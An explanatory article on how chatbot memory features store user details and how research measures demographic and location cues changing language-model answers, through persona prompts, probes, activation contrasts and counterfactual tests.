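# How demographic and location cues change the answers of language models with memory

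## What a chatbot with memory knows about its user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so a memory feature saves facts or summaries from past conversations and adds them to the model's input in later ones. ChatGPT has had such a feature since 2024, and Claude and Gemini now have one too. The saved facts can include the user's name, gender, age or country, and they can change the model's answers. Users often want this, but answers can also change on questions where it should not matter who is asking. Researchers have begun to measure when this happens and to whom.

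*Personalisation or Prejudice?* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2026) includes a test in which Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, was asked whether a social media post was hate speech. The post's writer said there was a 94% chance they would hate any song a girl sings. Llama answered yes when the question came after the words "You are from United States", and no when only the country was changed, to Saudi Arabia. Piot and colleagues classify the post as hate speech, so by their standard the second answer is a mistake, and a moderator who relied on it would leave the post up.

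A model's context is all the text it reads before it answers, including the question, the conversation so far, any stored facts about the user, and usually a system prompt, which the operator or product supplies and the user does not normally see. A cue is any part of the context that signals a person's demographic group or location. "You are from Saudi Arabia" is an explicit cue because it states the attribute. An implicit cue, such as a first name, a dialect, or an earlier conversation about bus times in Riyadh, only allows a guess. Personalisation is any change in a model's answers that depends on who the user is or seems to be, whether or not anyone asked for it.

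Researchers wrote the Saudi sentence to imitate a chatbot's memory. Such text is called a persona prompt, and it comes in two forms. A role assignment instructs the model to be a person from some group, while a user description describes the user as a member of that group. Llama got a role assignment. The full experiment, with twelve countries and five open models, used the more forceful wording "Adopt the identity of someone from" the country. A chatbot's memory would more likely hold something like "the user lives in Saudi Arabia", which describes the user and leaves the model to answer as itself. The Llama case is a reason to look closely at memory, but it proves little about memory's effects because a model may well treat the two forms differently.

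Comparing the two answers is a simple counterfactual test. The tester repeats the question and changes only the cue, so any difference in the answers comes from the cue. This works only if the model otherwise gives the same answer each time. Chatbots often don't, so testers either reduce the randomness, as Piot and colleagues did, or ask many times. The two answers alone can't show whether the Saudi cue caused an error or the American cue corrected one. That requires a baseline, the model's answer to the same question with no information about the person. If Llama calls the post hateful without a country cue, the Saudi cue caused the error; otherwise, the American cue corrected an error Llama makes by default.

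### How a remark becomes part of a later prompt

A chatbot with memory writes descriptions of the user's details and preferences, based on past conversations, and adds them to the model's context. The model doesn't change. Companies may also train future models on chats, but that is a separate process with its own setting. For example, a user named Amina might paste a job application into a chatbot and write, "Can you get this down to one page? We're moving from Leeds to Lyon in March and the school wants it by Friday."

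1. The system reads the conversation, either while it is going on or later in the background. It reads the pasted letter as well as the message.
2. It writes down what might be useful another time: "User's name is Amina. User is moving from Leeds to Lyon in March. User has applied for a job at a school." The request to shorten a letter leaves no trace.
3. It stores these lines with Amina's account, outside the model.
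4. In April Amina opens a new conversation and asks, "How do I register with a doctor?" The system selects from its store whatever seems to bear on the question.
5. It inserts the selection as ordinary text ahead of the question, for instance: "About the user: Amina, moved from Leeds to Lyon in March." The model reads the system prompt, this note and the question as one text, and answers about France.

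So far the note has been useful, since Amina never had to mention France. Suppose Amina next asks whether a post in a parents' group is hateful. If the note is still in the context, the model reads a first name and a French city before the post. The city is an explicit cue to location, and the name is an implicit cue to gender and perhaps religion, though Amina never offered it as information about either.

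Step 4 therefore matters a good deal. In an older design that Anthropic still runs for some business customers, every new conversation outside a project gets context from a summary of past chats that is refreshed every 24 hours. A cue in that summary then precedes every question, related or not. ChatGPT and Gemini look for stored material that seems likely to help with the question. That should keep out some irrelevant cues, but only to the extent that the software can predict which facts matter.

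### What the three products store

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes three generations of ChatGPT's memory. The first, saved memories, came in April 2024. OpenAI says ChatGPT wrote these during a conversation and relied on strong hints, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. They went stale, since a note like this one remained after the trip ended. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past chats to compose a picture of the user without being asked to remember anything. The 2026 version is built entirely on dreaming and revises entries as time passes, so a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record of a visit in July 2026. OpenAI released this version first to paying subscribers in the United States and planned to reach free users within weeks, after cutting the computing needed to serve them about fivefold.

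A saved memory is a line that the user can find and delete, and it remains even if the user deletes the chat it came from. A synthesised summary keeps changing as ChatGPT updates what it remembers. Users write custom instructions themselves to tell ChatGPT what it should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may also use the account name when the setting for referring to past chats is on, so the name can act as a cue even if the user has never given it in conversation. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

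Users can inspect part of what ChatGPT remembers about them in a memory summary. Below some answers, ChatGPT also lists sources that contributed, such as a past chat or saved memory. But OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a response. A user who suspects that gender or nationality shaped an answer cannot confirm it by reading the settings page. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but does not delete the original chat or file.

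Claude's current memory is a set of short files on separate topics, which Claude writes during conversations. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the files cover the user's role and projects, working style, technical preferences, and the people and places in the user's work and life. Memory is on by default for individual accounts and off for teams and businesses until an owner allows it. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats when the user asks, and the passages it finds enter the context too.

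Claude differs from other chatbots by filtering sensitive subjects out of its memory. By default it does not store health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Users can opt in, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can then take into account when it suggests recipes. Claude does not store immigration status or criminal history even if the user asks. The filter removes many explicit cues before they reach a later conversation, but it is less effective against implicit ones. A file on people and places will contain names and cities, and a model can use "Amina" and "Lyon" to guess some of what the filter left out.

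According to Google's product page *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini can use Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube alongside past chats and custom instructions, if the user connects them, and it determines for each prompt whether any of these could help. Google was still calling this a beta and had not made it available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. In November 2026, Google added a page where users can read and correct what Gemini has stored. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how the page sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and keeps a history of changes. Officially, only adult subscribers in the United States get it, but Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad.

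Users can also move memories from one company's chatbot to another's. Google's *Make the switch* describes an import feature in which the user asks the old chatbot for a summary and pastes it into Gemini, which then has facts such as a sibling's name or where the user grew up. Anthropic has an experimental version of this feature. An import can therefore turn one chatbot's guess about the user into a plain statement in another's memory.

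### How location reaches the model

A chatbot can get a user's location most directly when the user states it, whether today or a year ago. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has mentioned living near San Francisco and should from then on get suggestions for that area. Software can also infer the location, as Google's business version of Gemini does from recent conversations, according to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*.

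The product may supply the user's location without the user's help. According to OpenAI's help page on web search, ChatGPT may use an approximate location based on the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Sharing the device's own location is optional and off by default. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the device, the IP address and the home or work addresses in the user's Google account as sources for a general area. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, a service built around privacy, passes questions on to other companies' models along with the date, the time zone and a preferred system of units, which it guesses from the user's region. The time zone and units are weak cues, but they rule out most of the world. Duck.ai adds the city only if the user switches that on.

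The language of a message also suggests where the user is. A question in Polish points to Poland more strongly than any time zone does. Spanish narrows the location much less, and English less still, although a spelling such as "colour" makes an American user unlikely. No setting controls these cues, because they are part of the question.

Location can also affect answers indirectly, through web search. ChatGPT may use memory to rewrite a search query, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. The rewritten query changes which pages the model reads, so two users could get different answers even from a model that otherwise treated them alike.

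Turning memory off doesn't remove everything a chatbot can know about its user. In ChatGPT, the location setting is in a different menu. Past chats stay in the account, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. To have a conversation without stored facts, the user has to open a temporary chat and choose the unpersonalised version before sending the first message. This version also leaves out custom instructions. According to Google, temporary chats in Gemini still use the last 24 hours of the chat as context. Whatever the settings, a chatbot can also infer facts about the user from the message itself. If someone asks about maternity leave in Polish, for example, it can infer their likely country and gender.

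### What 2,050 memory entries contained

Company documents describe what memory may hold. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had actually saved, using chat histories donated by 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The users obtained their histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data that a company keeps on them. Dash and colleagues searched the records for the tool ChatGPT uses to write saved memories and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users, an average of about 32 for each of the 65.

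The best-known result is that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found only 84 messages with an explicit request. This probably undercounts requests somewhat, because people can ask in other words, and because the search terms quoted in the paper are English while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Still, the true share of requests would have to be many times larger to change the overall result, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's description of saved memories as dependent on strong hints. Most users' entries built up through ordinary conversation, and the newer system, which needs no request, can only make this more common.

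Of all memory entries, 28% held personal data as defined by the GDPR, which is roughly anything that relates to an identifiable person. Names were the most common kind, appearing in 41% of those entries, closely followed by details of economic, social or cultural identity. Data that the law treats as especially sensitive, such as health, religion and ethnic origin, made up only 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information of this kind. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100, so the 28% is a rough figure.

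Dash and colleagues also report psychological information in 52% of entries. Machine labels for this information agreed with human labels 93% of the time. Most of it is less alarming than the term suggests, since nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which covers any preference, wish or goal. The others include entries about feeling lonely despite having friends and using marijuana to slow down. An entry about loneliness contains no explicit information about age or gender, but it gives the model more to guess from than a country name does.

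The paper reports that 84% of memory entries are grounded in what the user said, based on how much of an entry's wording also appears in the user's whole history, including earlier memories. The figure falls to 63% when entries are compared only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they are compared only with the message that triggered the entry. Including earlier memories can inflate the 84% figure, because an error that ChatGPT stored in March would then count as support for an entry in May. In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o judged 77% of entries to be stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% to be logical inferences, 5% to be weakly supported and 4% to be unsupported.

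Some of the ratings are low only because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. Others are low because ChatGPT inferred too much. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true and harmless. The same kind of inference would matter more if someone looked up Ramadan fasting times for a colleague and ChatGPT recorded that the user is Muslim. If all of the weakly supported and unsupported entries were wrong, the average user with memories would have about three false ones, each of which ChatGPT could treat as fact in later conversations.

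Dash and colleagues also trained models to rewrite a user's message so that it reveals less. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. The rewritten question gets much the same answer, and more than 94% of the rewrites prevented a memory system from attributing the sensitive fact to the user. The method is sensible when the answer does not need the personal fact, but it would not suit a question about drug interactions, where the answer depends on that fact.

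### When a different answer is the right one

Every measurement in this field depends on distinguishing warranted from unwarranted differences between users' answers. A difference is warranted when the right answer depends on the fact that separates the users. For example, how much notice a landlord must give depends on the country, a recipe should come in grams for one reader and in cups for another, and a reply should normally be in the language of the question. A difference is unwarranted when the right answer does not depend on the person, as when a user asks whether a sum is correct, whether a quotation is genuine, or whether a post meets a stated definition of hate speech.

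The same cue can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to another. Amina's location, Lyon, should affect the answer to her question about doctors but not the verdict on the post from the parents' group. Whether a model should use location therefore depends on the request, and a filter that removed it everywhere would make many answers worse. Failing to adapt is also an error. OpenAI illustrates stale memory with a user who is back home in California, asks for takeaway food, and gets a list of places open at five in the morning in Singapore.

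Many cases are less clear. Few people would object if a model explained a diagnosis to a twelve-year-old in shorter words than to an adult, as long as the substance was the same, but they should object if the shorter version left out a warning. The hate speech question is also ambiguous. Someone in Saudi Arabia who asks whether a post is hate speech might mean "is it illegal here?", and then the country matters. Piot and colleagues instead asked for a verdict to compare with a label that people had already given the post, and that label does not change with the country in the prompt. A defender of Llama could still argue that it was told to be a Saudi and gave the answer it predicted a Saudi would give. I think that defence has some force when the model is assigned a role, though making it means admitting that the answer rests on a stereotype. It has very little force when the prompt describes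 the user, because the description only tells the model who is asking.

A counterfactual test cannot determine whether a difference between two users' answers is appropriate. A model that quotes French law to Amina and British law to her sister in Leeds will show a large difference, so the test's designers have to decide beforehand what the right answer depends on. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's memory evaluations test whether a model carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. All three reward the model for using what it has stored. Checking that a stored fact does not change an unrelated answer takes a different kind of test, with questions whose right answers are already fixed. Collections of labelled posts provide thousands of such questions.

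## How a model turns a cue into a different answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list in a few dozen steps called layers. The model chooses the next word based on the activation at the last token of the context, so a name or a city can change an answer only by changing that activation. With open models, researchers can read the activations and look for information about the user in them.

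### Guessing what the user has not said

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, infer a user's age, gender, race or income when the user never states it. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user said hello and then made six requests, such as asking what else to try for someone whose favourite food is miso soup. The foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits came from a list of 404 items that social science articles or an existing bias test link to a particular group, for example miso soup to Asian people, beer to men, and going to the mall to teenagers. In the control conversations, the user talked about things such as bread, water and watching films.

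Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to find out which group the model inferred the user belonged to. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a group from an activation. They trained the probes only on greetings. Some greetings stated the attribute ("Hi, I'm a Hispanic woman") and others gave no information about it, so the probes could also predict "no information". After each greeting they added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is", or the same with another attribute, and recorded the activation. Later they inserted that sentence at several points in the test conversations, recorded the probe's prediction and removed the sentence.

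After six requests with stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in the control conversations. For Llama the rate rose from zero to 24.6%, and for OLMo it stayed at zero. Stereotypically Hispanic items raised the rate of classification as Hispanic from zero to 89% for Gemma, 54% for Llama and 5% for OLMo.

Asking the model directly reveals little of this. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most about 2% of answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A developer who checks for hidden assumptions by asking the chatbot directly will probably conclude that there are none.

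The probe readings may also be inaccurate. Gemma's probe classified the user as a child in every control conversation, although the user had only talked about things like bread and water. Perhaps the probe was responding to the short, simple requests. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on stated attributes, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues had, and then tested them on real conversations, where the correct answer was whatever the model itself chose in multiple-choice questions about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on further examples with stated attributes but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the real conversations. So the exact percentages for Gemma and Llama may be off. A measure that needs no probe does support the Asian result for Gemma. The share of conversations in which "Asian" was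 the most likely of the four races to complete the unfinished sentence rose from under 1% to 98%.

Real users also rarely put six stereotypes into six messages. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, guess seven attributes from each of 7,481 real conversations whose users had reported their own details. Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes on which Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group.

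The guesses improve with more text. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama, given users' chat logs with personal details removed, scored 0.86 out of 1 for guessing country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The guesses for country and gender settled within the first 5% of a user's history. Llama relied on stereotypes, treating technical topics as male and fluent English as American, and it misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as American or British. A memory compiled from months of chats is more like these logs than like a single conversation, so it probably gives a model a good deal of material for both right and wrong guesses.

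### When the user has already said who they are

Stereotyped cues can affect a model even after the user has stated their identity. In another set of conversations, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández had the user state an identity in the greeting and then mention items linked to a different group. When a user introduced themselves to Gemma as non-binary and made neutral requests, the probe still classified them as non-binary at the end of the conversation 85% of the time. This fell to 37% with stereotypically female items and 27% with stereotypically male ones. Gemma's answers also changed. On questions where gender matters, such as which pronouns to put in a social media bio, the share of answers that mentioned only the user's stated gender dropped from 57% to 31% after female items.

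The probe did worst on Black users who mentioned Hispanic items, classifying them as Black 24% of the time and as Hispanic 74%. Gemma's probe also misclassified most White users who mentioned Asian, Black or Hispanic items. Items linked to White people had very little effect, and the probe still classified Black users who mentioned them as Black 97% of the time. Llama's probe matched stated identities more often, though it classified women with stereotypically male interests as men in 39% of readings.

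In a chatbot with memory, an explicit cue and the implicit cues around it can therefore have opposing effects on the answer. A saved line such as "user is non-binary" may not outweigh the implicit cues if the rest of the context is about clothing design.

### Why a readable attribute may have no effect

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The model may ignore the information, just as a recruiter might ignore the home address on a CV.

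In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, loan and credit score, and differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. In Gemma 3, the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from layer to layer almost to the end of the model, but the model approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence.

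Tripathy and Buckmann then artificially added the difference to the activations, a technique called steering. At sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all of the targeted decisions. The signal for race could therefore change a decision, although it normally did not. The result is less alarming because they added five to forty times the natural difference. Gemma 3 responded much more when they pushed White-named applications towards the Black pattern than when they did the reverse, while the opposite was true of another model, Qwen2.5.

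Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a similar gap in questions about work. They measured how closely a model's activations matched those for sentences in which a user claims expertise. In several models, this measure changed when a user added only their race or gender, but the reading level of the answer hardly changed. Adding income changed both. Steering the activations showed that the measure affects behaviour. When Fuentes and Mueller raised it, one small Gemma model recommended hiring 75% of job candidates instead of 50%, and when they lowered it, the model recommended hiring 25%. The changes that race and gender cause without steering may be too small to affect the reading level.

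### The activation contrast

These experiments leave open whether an answer changes more when the activations change more. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested this with film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write matched five-turn dialogues. In the cued version, each user message contains one implicit cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, a bit of slang or a question about playground games. The neutral version follows the same topics but replaces the cues with neutral phrases. Neither version names a group, and both end with the same request for five films, with only title and year.

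With randomness switched off, five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters all answered 50 matched pairs for each of nine conditions: Black, Asian and White; male and female; child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

Yan and colleagues then compared the model's activations at the last token of the request. By that point the model has taken in the whole dialogue and is about to write the first title. They subtracted the neutral activation from the cued one. The result, the activation contrast, is a list of numbers that records what the cues changed. To get a single figure, they divided the length of this difference by the length of the activation for the bare request, with no dialogue before it:

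s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

A stands for an activation, and the double bars denote length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Real activations have thousands of numbers. In this example, which uses three, the cued activation is (7, 9, 3), the neutral one is (5, 7, 2) and the one for the bare request is (6, 8, 0). The difference between the cued and neutral activations is (2, 2, 1), and its length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The bare request's activation has length √(36 + 64) = 10. So s = 3/10 = 0.3, and the cues moved the activation by three tenths of the length of the bare request's activation. Activations are much longer in some layers than in others, and without the division those layers would dominate the average.

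The researchers averaged s over ten layers, which they chose by activation patching. In this method, the model reads the neutral dialogue, but the researchers replace its last activation at one layer with the one from the cued dialogue. If this moves the probabilities for the first word of the answer most of the way to those of the cued run, that layer carries the cue's effect. Unlike a probe reading, this is causal evidence, but it covers only the first word, and the substituted activation carries everything that differs between the two dialogues.

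To compare the outputs, Yan and colleagues measured how much the plot summaries of the two film lists differed in meaning, and counted how many of the five films GPT-4o labelled as associated with the cued group. A human annotator labelled a sample of 90 titles and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the race labels but only 63% of the age labels, so the age results are less reliable.

Black cues and child cues shifted the recommendations of all five models, and White cues shifted none. The effects of the other cues varied by model. Llama's recommendations shifted in seven of the nine conditions, and the smaller Qwen model's in four. Where recommendations shifted, s usually rose with the size of the shift. The correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they rose together perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama. For Black cues it was between 0.49 and 0.85,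 depending on the model and the measure. For White cues it was at most 0.34.

Some link between the two was to be expected, since the model computes its answer from these activations. The White condition is more informative. The White dialogues also differ in wording from their neutral partners, but they did not disturb the film list, as they should have if any change of wording could. This may be because the films a model recommends by default are already the ones it would pick for a White user. Holmov and colleagues found some support for this when they decoded the average user in three models as male, European and middle-income, although the models' confidence in these attributes was low.

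### Two cues at once

A memory usually holds several facts about a person. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote shorter dialogues with two cues from one dimension and two from another, such as race and age, and compared them with dialogues that contained only one pair. In the three models they report this comparison for, the joint shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. If the race cues alone moved the list by 0.20 and the age cues alone by 0.10, both together would move it by roughly 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30.

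Both cues remained in the models' activations. A weighted sum of the two single-cue contrasts reproduced the combined contrast considerably better than either did alone, and contrasts from another dialogue reproduced almost none of it. So the loss probably happens, at least in part, between the activations and the written list. In a list of five films, one that reflects the user's age often takes a place that could have gone to one reflecting race. Part of the loss may also be an artefact of the measure. If almost any change in wording alters the list a little, adding the two cues' separate shifts counts that alteration twice.

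In a few cases, one cue changed the effect of another. With Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the other cues were female, and by 10 when they were male. But only 12 of the 405 interactions that Yan and colleagues tested remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On this evidence, testing one cue at a time is more likely to overstate the combined effect of a full profile than to understate it, but it can miss the effects of particular combinations.

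### From film lists to verdicts

A small change in a model's activations can replace one film recommendation with another, because the model picks five titles from thousands and many have nearly equal scores. A hate speech verdict has only two possible values, so it changes only when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a model scores "hateful" 0.4 points above the threshold and a cue lowers that score by 0.5 points. The verdict changes to "not hateful". If the score had been 3 points above the threshold, the user would see the same verdict with or without the cue. An internal shift of a given size might therefore reverse a number of borderline verdicts and leave the clear ones unchanged, and a correlation measured on film recommendations cannot predict how many verdicts would be reversed.

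Film recommendations and hate-speech verdicts also differ in content. A model that has just read about Kwanzaa can stay on the subject by recommending films about Black culture. A verdict of "hateful" or "not hateful" has no room for the subject, so the cue would have to change it indirectly, such as through an assumption about what people in the group find offensive. Film recommendations also have no correct answer, so a shift in them is not an error, and it may be what a parent would want if the user seems to be a child.

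Results for one kind of recommendation don't always hold for another. When Yan and colleagues asked Llama for articles instead of films, the link between s and the share of group-associated titles held for Black cues but disappeared for female ones. The mortgage experiment is closer in form to hate speech detection, since both involve a yes-or-no decision on a sensitive matter. In that experiment, the signal was present but the decisions did not differ. Companies train models to avoid discrimination, and lending is an obvious place for that training to have an effect. Tests on posts are needed to find out whether it also affects how models judge them.

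### What could explain a shift

One explanation is that models learn stereotypes in training. Their training text associates certain groups with certain tastes, jobs and opinions, so a cue that suggests a group also leads the model to draw on those associations. If so, changing only the model's internal estimate of the user should change the answer, even when the input text stays the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues report such evidence for gender, age, education and class in *What Kind of User Are You?* In an example from Holmov and colleagues, lowering the inferred income from middle to low made a model's travel suggestions cheaper. In their tests on Llama, such edits changed the intended attribute in 78% of cases, but also changed other attributes in 37%.

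Stereotypes may also be more task-specific than this account assumes. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of a Gemma model. This weakened its association of jobs with race and gender, but the model could still infer race and gender from names. If a model can lose its bias in one task and still recognise the group, it may have a strong stereotype about jobs and none that affects its judgement of posts.

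Another explanation is compliance. A model trained to be helpful may treat a note about the user as a request to use it. Experimenters sometimes make this request explicitly. The system prompts in *Tailored to you* (2026) told the model to use the information provided but not to speculate further about the person. The film dialogues contained no such instruction, although someone who chats about their life for five turns and then asks for recommendations is arguably inviting the model to use what they said. If compliance fully explained the shift, telling the model to ignore demographics should end it. Yan and colleagues tried that, and it made almost no difference to Mistral's recommendations. This is only weak evidence against compliance, because models can fail to follow instructions even when nothing conflicts with them.

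The model may also be reacting to the wording or topic of the cue without assuming anything about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out, since a cue about Kwanzaa also introduces Kwanzaa as a topic. Evidence from real conversations supports this explanation. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues placed questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics after real chats. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between the most distant demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of job hunting lowered it. For two users who had discussed different topics, Gemma's recommendations differed by an average of $1,678 if the users belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they did not.

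A model that reacts to the topic of a conversation can still disadvantage a group. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Removing the model's estimate of the user's age would do little to fix this if the model is responding to the words "job search".

A counterfactual test could separate these explanations. The model would judge the same set of posts for four users: the one from the earlier example who looks up Ramadan fasting times for a colleague, one who looks them up for themselves, one who only says "I'm Muslim", and, as a baseline, one about whom it knows nothing. If the verdicts change in the same way for the first two users but not for the third, the model is reacting to the subject of Ramadan. If they change for the second and third but not for the first, it is reacting to the user's religion.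 Repeating the test with a line that says the user's details have no bearing on the task would show how much of the change is compliance.

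## How researchers imitate memory with persona prompts

The test with the Ramadan fasting times requires users who ask the same question and differ in only one respect. Real users differ in many ways, and outsiders cannot edit the memories in their private accounts. So researchers write the memories themselves and run counterfactual tests on invented users, with millions of prompts if they can afford it. They also have to decide how the invented user's group should appear in the context, and that decision can change the result as much as the choice of group does.

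### Ways of telling a model who is asking

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) collected persona prompts from 47 papers and sorted them by how they introduced the person's perspective and by the words that signalled the group. Researchers who test chatbots must also choose whether to put the cue in the system prompt or in the user's message.

| Type of prompt | Sample | Would a chatbot's memory produce it? |
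|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | "You are a concerned mother." | No. Memory describes the user. |
| User description in the system prompt | "The user is a concerned mother." | Yes, in much this form. |
| Explicit statement in the user message | "I am 27 years old." | No, but users sometimes type it themselves. |
| Memory-style line with a name | "User name is Tyrone" | Yes. Names are the most common personal data in ChatGPT's saved memories. |
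| Memory-style line with a label | "User is a Black male" | Sometimes. Claude leaves out race unless the user opts in. |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." | No. The cue lies in the wording of the question. |
| Human chat history | A real user's earlier chat about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Yes, if the product retrieves old chats. |
| Synthetic chat history | A chat in which a second model played the user | No. |

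The hate speech experiment with twelve countries assigned the model a role, but models sometimes take on an identity without being assigned one. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that they were talking to a person from a given group, and some answers began as if the model itself belonged to that group ("As someone living with a chronic condition"). The smaller models were especially likely to do this.

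Experimenters usually paste in one whole conversation, so none of the samples quite matches ChatGPT's summaries of many chats. A pasted conversation about a luxury holiday adds a few hundred words about hotels and wine to the prompt, while a summary might keep a single line. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) at least separates two parts of a real product by switching the user profile and the retrieved memories on and off independently.

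### The same personas through six cues

Studies of bias have typically used one cue to represent a group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They defined ten personas by one attribute each: three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age bands. They conveyed each persona to the model through six different cues. Four were a name or an explicit statement of the attribute, placed in either the system prompt or the user message. The other two were chat histories, one written by a real person and one by a model. Every combination of persona and cue had five variants, such as five different names, so that no result depended on a single variant.

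The names came from North Carolina's voter register, and at least 90% of the voters with each name had to belong to the group it represented. No such name exists for non-binary people, so Weeber and colleagues used unisex names. Many men and women also have these names, so we can learn little from a missing effect there. The human chats came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between chatbots and paid participants from 75 countries, often about the participants' values or controversial topics.

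The 1,666 questions consisted of 500 requests for advice on health, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, 500 medical claims to judge true or false, 500 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and 166 requests for a text on a political issue. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered each question three times under each condition. They produced about 10.5 million responses, including the no-cue baseline.

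Weeber and colleagues compared cues using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two cues put all the results in the same order. The correlation was 0.91 to 0.96 between any two cues and 0.68 to 0.88 between any two models, so switching models changed the results more than switching cues did. On this measure, a researcher might reasonably pick whichever cue is easiest to use.

The differences between groups depended on the cue. Five kinds of advice and three other tasks were each tested for gender, race and age, making 24 comparisons. The groups differed significantly in 1 of the 24 with names in the system prompt, in 9 with human chat histories, and in 20 with explicit statements in the user message. In 12 of the 15 comparisons where human chats produced no significant difference, at least one other cue did. Another cue reproduced the pattern found with human chats in only 2 of the 9 comparisons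 where those chats produced a difference.

Stating a user's demographics in the prompt can produce very different results from giving the model real chats. When the user message stated an age, the models recommended salaries $7,849 higher for people aged 55 or over than for people under 35, although the questions already gave the user's experience. With chats by real people from the same age groups, the models recommended $177 less for the older group, a difference that was not significant. On the Reddit posts, when users stated their race, the models agreed with Reddit's verdict 4 percentage points more often for White users than for Black users. After real chats, they agreed 1.2 points less often for White users. Both differences were significant.

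Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats "I am 60 years old", placed directly before a question, as a request to take age into account. This compliance explanation only partly fits the ordering from 1 to 9 to 20, because people chatting about pets aren't making any such request. The 9 is also unreliable. Each persona had only five human chats, on subjects those five people chose, and the significance test treated the thousands of answers that followed as independent evidence. If the five people in one group happened to talk mostly about pets, that alone could produce an apparent group difference.

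### A bias that changes direction

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, covered fewer groups than Weeber and colleagues but added dialect. They compared Black users with White users, and male users with female users, in the United States. They started with 501 questions about health, salaries and legal rights, for which the right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. They then varied the cities, jobs and phrasing and added the cues, which gave 14.8 million prompts. They tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode switched off.

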